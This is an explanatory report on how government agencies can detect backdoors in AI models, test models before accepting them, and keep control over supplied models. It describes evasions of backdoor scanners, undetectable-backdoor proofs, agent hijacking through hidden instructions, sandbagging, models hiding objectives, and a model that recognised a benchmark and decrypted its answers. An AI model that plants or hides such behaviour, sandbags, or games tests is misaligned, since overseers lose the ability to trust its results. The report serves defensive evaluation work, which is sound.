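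Weight analysis is fast once the classifier exists. One team's detector checked a whole round of malware models in about ten minutes, although it took 34 hours on a round of object-detection models. Building the reference collection takes far more computing time. According to Reese and colleagues, even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful GPU, and the teams received 1,000 of them in the first round. For the first round of large language models, in April 2024, they received only 12 models.

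### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model. The analyst picks an output that an attacker might want and searches for a small change to the input that forces the model to produce it. In simple form, the search looks for the trigger *t* that minimises

average over clean inputs *x* of loss(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*) + *λ* × size(*t*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* + *t* is a clean input with the trigger added, and *y* is the suspect output. The loss is small when the model produces *y*. The second term, with weight *λ*, penalises large triggers, because a big enough change to a picture can make any model produce any output. The computer starts with a random *t*, calculates which small adjustment would reduce the total fastest, makes it, and repeats this many times.

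The analyst then judges whether the trigger is suspicious, either because it is unusually small or because it works on nearly every input. If a patch must cover a third of the image to make the model classify arbitrary pictures as "stop" signs, but a patch of a few pixels makes it classify them all as "speed limit" signs, the model probably has a backdoor. Unlike weight analysis, this method gives the analyst a candidate trigger to test and show to the supplier.

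Searching fully for every possible output is slow. A scanner called K-Arm tries all the outputs briefly, then concentrates on those whose triggers are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Object detectors are harder to scan because they examine many regions of each picture. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The ODSCAN scanner dropped unpromising regions early and finished in a few hundred seconds.

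In text, a computer cannot gradually change one word into another the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. The scanner PICCOLO therefore represents each unknown word in the trigger as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those gradually. This search produces a few likely trigger words, and PICCOLO then checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to them. Its AUC was around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

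An attacker who knows about these searches can prepare for them. Researchers in the programme developed an attack called GRASP, which keeps the backdoor working but changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that step-by-step searches no longer find the trigger.

### Scores by kind of model

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. A dash means there is no score to compare.

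| Round | Kind of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection, two designs | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
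| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection, varied designs and data | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Playing a simple game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic on a network | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The game-playing score in the last column comes from a related method that measures how strongly each part of the input affects the model's decisions, without reconstructing a trigger.

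Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The two object-detection rounds help explain why. In August 2022, the models came in two designs trained on a single dataset, so the reference models closely resembled the suspect models, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. In February 2023, the designs and datasets varied. One form of weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.52, which is close to guessing, and the best one scored 0.75. Trigger inversion, which examines each model on its own, barely declined. Weight analysis is therefore a good choice when an agency can build a collection of models like the one it is buying.

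Detectors had trouble with unfamiliar models even within one kind of task. NIST tested the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Detectors from a team led by the chip designer ARM did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors became more general from round to round. Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial new work. The detector for game-playing models was an exception, scoring 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a changed one without adjustment.

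The tests also covered only a tiny part of what an attacker or developer might do. For the February 2021 round, the testers counted about 900 million possible combinations of model design, training settings and trigger, but they had about 300 models to analyse.

With the same data and type of trigger, weight analysis also became less accurate as models got larger. A small network has to change individual weights a lot to learn a backdoor, while a large one can spread the change thinly over many. Backdoors are hardest to detect in large networks trained on easy tasks, because these networks have so much unused capacity. But part of the drop in accuracy may have another cause. A larger model also has more features, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which features matter.

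Weak backdoors, which only sometimes respond to their trigger, are also harder to recognise. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed in object detectors often worked on only 50% to 70% of inputs. The same kind of search can find patches that work more than half the time in clean models, so a weak result is ambiguous. The April 2024 language-model round avoided this problem by including only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The rare-symbol backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pre-training would have been far too unreliable to qualify, but a state that can try many times might still find such a backdoor useful.

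Combining detectors improved the results. In the December 2020 round, the testers trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams, and it had a cross-entropy of 0.148. A combination of only five detectors did almost as well, at 0.149. Both clearly beat combinations of detectors from any single team. An agency would therefore do better with a few scanners from different developers than with several versions of one.

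### Natural Trojans

Some clean models look as if they have backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who notices can exploit this just like a planted trigger. IARPA calls such accidental weaknesses natural Trojans. They caused many false alarms, especially in trigger inversion, which finds any small change that controls the output, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

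Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the March 2021 round they were 36 out of 252, so an agency that rejected every model flagged by at least half of those detectors would have lost one clean model in seven. If only 1% of the models on offer had backdoors, at most about one in fifteen of the rejected models would actually have a backdoor.

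In several rounds, the wrongly flagged models had more often gone through strong adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately distorted inputs so that it learns to resist them. A defense against one attack may therefore make a model more likely to be wrongly flagged for another. In the March 2021 round, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. These patterns did not hold in every round, and the researchers could not say whether the models had exploitable weaknesses or the detectors had simply made mistakes.

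A filter called Ex-Ray removes some of the false alarms. Suppose trigger inversion finds a patch that makes a model classify dogs as cats. Ex-Ray compares the patch's effect inside the model with the ordinary differences between dogs and cats. If the patch mainly supplies cat-like features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding the filter improved one older scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

An alarm is thus poor evidence that somebody sabotaged a model. It is still a reason to investigate, because an attacker can use a natural weakness as well as a planted one. Where the weakness came from may not matter much to an agency deciding whether to deploy the model, but an agency that wants to accuse a supplier needs other evidence.

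### Language models and BAIT

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are far too many possible inputs to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for instance, allows about 10^45 ten-token triggers. Attackers can also use a topic or the course of a conversation as a trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

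Yet two teams in the same programme achieved a perfect AUC on language models. One, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, used a scanner called BAIT, which searches for the output the attacker planted instead of the trigger.

BAIT uses the fact that language models write one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Suppose a model has learned to answer a secret phrase with "Click this link for more information". In its training data, "this link" followed "Click" so often, after so many unrelated questions, that the model tends to continue "Click" the same way even without the trigger. BAIT adds the same candidate first token to each of a set of ordinary prompts, checks which tokens are most likely to come next, and follows those continuations. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of starting points, a number a computer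 can handle. If a sequence remains almost certain whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor and shows the analyst the suspicious text.

The team also tested BAIT on a wider set of 125 models, including three that it had fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods that the team adapted. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) cites the same 0.98 average for a collection of 153 models with six types of attack.

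The perfect score deserves less weight than the results of these larger tests, because the sealed set in that round had only 12 models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Likewise, if it raised no false alarms on the six clean models, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

BAIT's success is compatible with the programme's pessimism because BAIT searches for a fixed piece of text, and each trigger in the April 2024 round produced one. BAIT never looks for the trigger itself, so an unusual trigger should not hinder it much, but varied output should. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, working in TrojAI, planted backdoors that respond to a topic such as computer science and make the model drop its safety rules. The model's answers then depend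 on what the user asks, so there is no single sentence to find. By contrast, the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned issued a fixed command to download a script, which this kind of search could look for.

Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker can also defeat BAIT by training the model on harmless answers that contain parts of the planted text. If "Click" often leads to something harmless, the model no longer reliably follows it with the rest of the planted text.

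Detection works well for backdoors with fixed outputs in models of up to about 9 billion weights, so the programme's verdict is too sweeping for those cases. The verdict is still reasonable for backdoors that change a model's general behaviour. The leading models that agencies want to use are also far larger than any TrojAI tested.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many available models are fine-tuned versions of a public original. An analyst who has both versions can compare them to find what the fine-tuning changed, which is much easier than determining whether anything in the model is wrong.

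In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Their most successful method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, layer by layer, and picks out the directions in which the model changed most. It then estimates how the remaining layers would turn each direction into words, and gives the analyst ranked lists of those words for each layer. If fine-tuning has trained the model to mention whales in response to a trigger, "whale" should be near the top.

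The team planted five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, which gave six cases, then made a stealthier variant of each, for 12 in all. In 11 of the 12, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words the method listed. This result measures how informative the lists are, not how often an analyst would detect a backdoor, because the researchers knew which word to look for and a real analyst would have to notice it among unrelated words.

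Other methods compare the two models' internal activity or their predictions on ordinary text. Comparing predictions worked as well as any other method on the standard backdoors. But these methods work only if the backdoor slightly affects the model even when the trigger is absent. To make the stealthier variants, the team penalised the model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on clean inputs. This removed most of the traces from its activity and predictions, but not from its weights. An attacker can fool the weight comparison by shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour. No single method withstood both tricks, so an analyst should compare both weights and behaviour.

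Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A version of their method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found something the model learned to detect, which need not be a backdoor, so the analyst still has to put the suspected trigger into a prompt and check how the model responds.

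The comparison also works only if the original model is clean. If someone poisoned the pre-training data, as Hu and colleagues did, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. The method is best suited to checking a contractor's changes to a model that the agency already trusts.

A related test uses the fact that a model with one backdoor tends to learn another more easily. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the suspect model and a clean model the same made-up triggers with matching responses. The test flags the suspect model if its initial error is lower than the clean model's by more than a set amount. Ownership watermarks may cause false alarms because they work by the same mechanism as backdoors. Some developers build in such a watermark, a secret phrase with a set reply, to prove a model is theirs.

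### Searching with queries only

Agencies often use a model through a company's servers, so they can't see its weights and can only send it text and read the answers. Random prompts are very unlikely to find a rare trigger, but a fine-tuned model's output sometimes drifts towards its training data when its replies are fed back to it as prompts.

Hasan and Hossain tested this idea on six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned to contain backdoors. They started with 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and fed each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The conversations triggered a backdoor in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt instead succeeded in only one of 120 attempts.

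Only 19.2% of the conversations revealed a backdoor. If each conversation independently had that chance, at least one in a set of 20 would succeed about 99% of the time. But no conversation revealed the backdoor in one of the models, which suggests that only some models leak their triggers. More conversations may not help with the rest.

Of the conversations the researchers' software flagged, 92% had activated a backdoor. Since all six models were backdoored, an agency cannot use this figure to estimate how often a flagged model would turn out to be clean. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms, still caught the same five models and used 60% fewer queries. The planted backdoors also responded to a specific word with an obviously malicious string. A subtly slanted answer or a flaw in code would be much harder for a tester to recognise.

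ICLScan, another method that needs only queries, checks whether a model learns a new backdoor from a few examples in its prompt. Hasan and Hossain report that it achieved nearly perfect scores with 10 to 20 queries. However, the tester must know in advance what type of malicious output to look for.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

Better scanners cannot find every backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

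The first proof concerns a tester who can only query the model. The attacker adds a hidden component that activates the backdoor when fine details of the input contain a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the attacker's private key can make such an input. A tester who found one by experiment would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof assumes that they are right, that the attacker controls how the model is made, and that the tester has realistic computing power. It applies to any kind of model.

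A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature checker. The second proof covers such testers, but only for certain simple networks whose first-layer weights are random. The attacker chooses weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot tell them from random ones, assuming that certain mathematical problems about lattices, which also underlie some modern encryption, are as hard as experts think.

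Some backdoors can be detected despite the theorem, and TrojAI's detectors found many. The second proof does not cover the more complicated networks behind today's language models. But the first proof rules out a general test that relies on queries alone, and a capable state could build a backdoor that queries would not reveal. An agency that fears such an attacker needs evidence of how the model was made as well as a scan.

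### What a clean scan allows an agency to say

The access that an agency has determines which methods it can use.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights | Many similar models, labelled clean or backdoored |
| Trigger inversion | Weights | Ordinary inputs and a list of outputs to test |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Weights | The weights of a clean original |
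| BackFlush's test | Weights | A clean model of the same kind |
| BAIT | Queries that return the probability of each token | Ordinary prompts |
| ICLScan | Queries | The type of malicious output |
| Feeding a model its own output | Queries | A way to recognise malicious output |

An agency that receives only text from a company's servers can use only the methods in the last two rows, which have the least evidence to support them. It can ask the company for token probabilities, which would let it run BAIT without the company sharing the model's weights.

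A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, but very weak evidence against other kinds. Even for the kinds it can find, the strength of the evidence depends on the scanner. If 1% of models have backdoors, and a scanner has a 57% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a model that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of having one. A report should therefore give the digest of the file scanned, the methods and thresholds used, and the error rates measured on similar models. For example, an agency could accurately report that two scanners found no sign of a backdoor with a fixed output, and that they caught nine in ten such backdoors in tests on models of the same design and size, but it could not conclude that the model is free of backdoors. If nobody has tested the scanners on models of that size, the agency has no detection rate to quote. No such tests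 have been made public for the largest models.

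## Testing how a model behaves before accepting it

Because a clean scan proves so little, an agency also has to give the model tasks and check the results. Governments have long required aircraft and radios to pass an acceptance test before anyone relies on them, but the practice is new for AI models. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing body of the US government, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in October 2026 EU agencies were trying out Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, on secure machines. Running such a model on its own machines keeps an agency's data in-house, but it doesn't change how the model behaves.

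### Building the test

Suppose an agency wants a model that summarises captured documents and writes small programs for its analysts. The agency first writes down who will use the model, in which languages and with which tools, and which mistakes would do the most harm. For example, omitting a name from a summary may do far more harm than writing a clumsy sentence.

The tests follow from that statement. Past work with known answers is the best material for them because it contains the file names, jargon and organisations the model will later process. An attacker might well choose one of these as a trigger.

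The agency can share some tests with the supplier to help it fix faults, but should keep the rest secret, because published tests end up in training data and developers choose which results to advertise. CAISI (2026), the US government's model-testing centre at NIST, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both public and unpublished tests. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished set that CAISI wrote, they scored 44% and 78%. The two sets also contain different kinds of problems, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gap. Overall, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures and about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick tests to suit its conclusion.

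An agency can keep its test questions secret only if it runs the model itself. A supplier that receives the questions on its own servers can record them, so the agency should assume they are no longer secret.

The agency must also set pass marks before it sees the results, and allow for chance when it sets them. If a model can solve 80% of tasks of a certain kind, its score on 500 of them will usually fall between 76.5% and 83.5%. A pass mark of 80% would therefore reject that model about half the time. To be fairly sure that a model solves at least 80%, the agency should set the mark at about 83%, which a model with a true rate of 80% would reach only about one time in twenty.

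Finally, a separate team attacks the model. Its members shouldn't work for the office that wants to buy the model, and they should be free to try things that the people who wrote the test didn't think of. Any attack that works becomes a test for the next model.

### Ability and political slant

A general loss of ability is the easiest failure to find, provided that the agency has set the model up properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when the testers left out a prompt that the developer recommends. An agency that didn't know about the prompt might have suspected sabotage. CAISI first reproduced some of the developer's published scores, which is an easy way to rule out setup errors. It also tested the compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to serve to its own users.

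Testers measure political slant by asking a model questions on sensitive subjects and counting how many of a government's talking points its answers agree with. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the same questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An agency that tested it only in English would have thought it nearly neutral, and its Chinese-speaking analysts would have received the slanted answers.

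Scores from different tests can't be compared. The security company Hirundo classed 89.8% of another Chinese model's answers as censored or aligned with the Communist Party, but it used its own questions and definition. Comparing models on the same test is more useful. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American ones.

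Matched pairs of questions can reveal a narrower slant. The tester changes one detail, such as the country accused of stealing trade secrets, and compares the answers. For the summarising model, the tester could insert the same damaging fact into otherwise identical documents about a Chinese and a French company, then count how often the summaries omit it for each company. This method can only detect slant on subjects the tester thought to include.

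### Hostile instructions

A model that reads captured files or incoming email must not obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. CAISI calls this form of prompt injection "agent hijacking" because it targets agents, which can act on what they read. To test for it, CAISI puts the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hides an attacker's instructions in one of them. The model fails if it carries out the attacker's task.

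In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models. The DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all within the simulation. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the results exclude any filters that DeepSeek's own service may add.

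The evaluation came with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read it with care. But the centre's later reports include some results favourable to Chinese models. The centre found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well.

For GLM-5.2, the testers collected 31 publicly known attacks and combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places. They chose the best attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, much as a real attacker would test an attack before using it. None of the attacks hijacked the model. The testers then used software that keeps rewriting an attack until it works on a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models that CAISI accessed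 through their makers' services. Those American models had their makers' extra filters switched on, so the comparison is partly between models with filters and a model without them.

An agency should set two pass marks, one for how well the model resists known attacks and one for how much effort it takes to find a new one. The second is harder to define because a better attacker needs less effort.

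The form of a test can also affect the result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. To find out what an AI agent would do, an agency has to give it tools and a task.

It also helps to know how much damage a hijacked agent could do. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers let the model attack a simulated company network. It got through 17 of 32 steps on average, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Testers who ran only one attempt would probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

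### Code that gets worse for certain clients

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The best-studied example is a model writing less secure code when the prompt mentions a client the Chinese government dislikes.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1. The security company's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the model's instructions, most of which said who the code was for. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model tested. Another AI model graded the code and was right about 91% of the time on 85 samples that a person also graded.

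R1 produced programs with serious flaws 19% of the time when no client was named, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly worse. With 120 comparisons, about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the similar effect of several related words is stronger evidence than the effect of any one of them.

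For *What's in America's Code?*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, a major contractor to the US government, tested how four Chinese models and one American one write code for American clients. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told that it was for a US federal agency, by 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth did not change, and the American model got no worse. The headline figure of "three of four" includes the 5% rise, which could easily be chance. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, largely because the models refused so many requests. That leaves about 200 runs per model, spread over many tasks and clients.

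Hirundo used a stricter measure on Qwen3-Coder, the Alibaba model for which it says Booz Allen found the 130% rise. According to Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, the company had the model build the same web service 190 times for each client, then ran and attacked the services, counting one as hackable only if an attack worked. Services for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*.

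With 190 services per client, the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 21 percentage points. Asking for secure code in the prompt didn't help, as the American contractor's services were then 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral client.

Hirundo has released a modified version of the model that it says removes the problem, so an alarming result helps to promote its own work. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that by 1 November no independent group had repeated the experiment and the Qwen team had not responded. The three studies used different models, clients and measures, and they broadly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

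They also disagree about the cause. Luria writes of "backdoors" and compares the models to sleeper agents. CrowdStrike thinks that DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write bad code. Training it to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well, since a saboteur would be unlikely to choose such a weak and noticeable effect. An agency deciding whether to buy the model doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the code is equally insecure either way.

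A tester needs about 400 programs for each client to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. Booz Allen points out that most companies run each prompt only once before buying, so they learn almost nothing about an effect of this kind. The tester should use the names of the agency and its contractors, and attack the finished programs as Hirundo did.

Testers should also read a model's reasoning where it is shown. In its reasoning, MiniMax M2.5, one of the models Booz Allen tested, quoted a rule against helping with military work. It still wrote the code, with more faults than usual, and did not mention the rule in its answer.

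### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the agency can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is because a model that fails each test with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing all *n* tests, and for 3,000 tests that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that answers 10,000 questions a day could still fail ten times a day. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million times would take about three million tests without a failure.

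Repeating a prompt provides less evidence than testing a new one. If the 3,000 tests are 300 prompts run ten times each, and failures depend mostly on the prompt, the limit is closer to 1%. NIST argues in AI 800-3, its guidance on evaluation statistics, that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for their results. They would then have to say which of these figures they mean.

The calculation also holds only for inputs like those tested, and a rare trigger is not among them. If a trigger consists of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. Even if each of the 3,000 test prompts consisted of 1,000 random tokens, and so contained about 1,000 runs of three, the chance of including the right one would be about one in 42 million. The model could therefore pass every test prompt and still fail every time an attacker used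 the trigger.

Tests are much more likely to include a trigger phrase such as "US defense contractor", because the agency's own work contains it. An attacker can make such a trigger harder to find by using the two-part triggers that Banerjee and Aarne describe. The official evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models report on ability, slant and resistance to attack. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, the center's remit also includes looking for backdoors, but passing the published evaluations is no evidence that a model has none.

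### Blind exercises

Researchers can check whether testers are able to uncover a model's hidden objective by training a model to have one and not telling the testers what it is. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic scoring system used in its training, even by exploiting that system's supposed flaws, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model.

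Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They searched the data, questioned the model and used tools that break its internal activity down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it did not find the goal. The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one way, because the training data contained documents that openly described the supposed flaws. Four teams and one model are also too few to give a detection rate. Still, most agencies that buy a model through a company's servers can only send it questions, as the fourth team did.

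*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Question-and-answer tests failed to catch models that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Looking inside the models seemed more promising but produced false alarms.

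Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been holding back. Further training is still a sensible precaution for an agency that has the weights and wants the model's full ability, whatever the reason for the poor performance.

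### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model before accepting it assumes that it will behave the same way in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets. The best model distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline.

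Models have become more capable since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests more often than before.

*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model behaved on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web. On two problems, after long and fruitless searches, the model considered whether the question came from a test. It worked out which test, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. The model was only trying to answer the question and had no hidden loyalty, but a score obtained this way does not measure its ability to search. Keeping the questions secret and running the test on a machine with no internet connection would have prevented this.

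A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. If it does, the zero-failures calculation is invalid, because the test inputs no longer represent the real ones. Even a model with no great intelligence can have a backdoor that exploits the same difference, for example by staying inactive until the input contains a date after the test or the name of a live network.

Agencies can make a test harder for the model to tell apart from real use by replaying real work, with its typing errors, long email chains and dull requests. They can also run the model alongside staff for a few months without acting on its output. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used a more direct method, suppressing the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more frequent. Only someone with access to the model's weights can do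 this, and nobody knows how to suppress all of that activity.

### Which failures the tests catch

The table assumes that the agency keeps its questions secret and repeats them enough times.

| Failure | How well acceptance tests catch it | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of ability | Very well | A model that holds back during tests |
| Broad political slant | Well, in the languages tested | A slant on one subject that nobody included |
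| Insecure code for certain clients | Fairly well, with hundreds of programs per client | Clients and wording that nobody compared |
| Obeying hidden instructions | Well for known attacks | Attacks designed for this particular model |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Hardly at all | Almost any trigger that the attacker keeps secret |
| Lasting loyalty to an attacker | Poorly, without weights and training data | A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test |

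## Keeping control of a model that a company supplies

An acceptance test only covers the model as it was on the day of the test. If the supplier later replaces the model, edits its instructions or switches it off, the result no longer applies, and the agency may not notice. The supplier's power to make these changes depends mainly on whose machines the model runs on.

### Four ways to run a model

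| Arrangement | Who can change, slow or stop the model | What the agency can check | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own service | The company, at any moment | Only the answers | Control, and the secrecy of its questions |
| A government cloud that a company runs | The cloud operator, and the model's maker if it has access | Logs, and file digests if the contract provides for them | Some speed in getting new models |
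| Weights on an isolated network | The agency's own administrators | The files and all traffic in and out | Money for machines and staff; new models arrive late |
| A model the agency adapts or trains | The agency | Its own training data | The most money and staff, and usually some ability |

The company's own service is the cheapest way to start, and it offers the newest models first. But the company can weaken the service in ways that are hard to prove, for example by sending difficult questions to a smaller model. It can also withdraw the service if it objects to how a customer uses it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

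The supplier's government can also force it to cut off access to a model. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration put export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). A foreign agency that depended on either model would have lost it because of a US government decision.

In a government cloud, the model's maker and the operator of the machines are often different companies. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security users, is an example. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands the model to the Defense Department or one of its main contractors and cannot access it afterwards. The agency therefore has to ask separately what the maker, the cloud operator and any contractor in between can do. Approval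 is also slow, and the department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret clearance.

If an agency runs the model on an isolated network, the supplier has no connection to the machines and can't interfere with them. This takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips can barely hold one copy, and an agency with thousands of users needs many such servers. Staff also have to bring in each new version by hand and repeat the tests. The largest obstacle is often the company, which may refuse to hand over its most valuable asset in a form that someone could steal.

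Models with public weights avoid that obstacle, and an agency can fine-tune them without the supplier's permission. The agency may have to accept a weaker model, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. It also inherits any backdoor in the original model. Only an agency that trains a model from scratch can inspect all the training data, and few could afford to train one as capable as the leading companies' models.

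### Controlling changes

Under any of these arrangements, the agency should fix the version it uses. Many services offer a general name that always points to the newest model and a dated name that points to one release. The dated name is better, but it may fix only the weights. The company can still change the system prompt, the filters that block certain requests, the software that runs the model, or the number of bits per weight. An unauthorised edit to the system prompt set off Grok's "white genocide" answers. The contract should therefore list every component that counts as part of the version and specify how long the company will keep that version available.

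An agency that holds the files can also require two approvals for each update:

1. The supplier signs the new version and sends it with a list of changes.
2. The agency tests it on a separate machine.
3. If the version passes, an official who did not run the tests adds the agency's signature.
4. The loading software checks both signatures and every file's digest, and refuses to start if anything fails to match.

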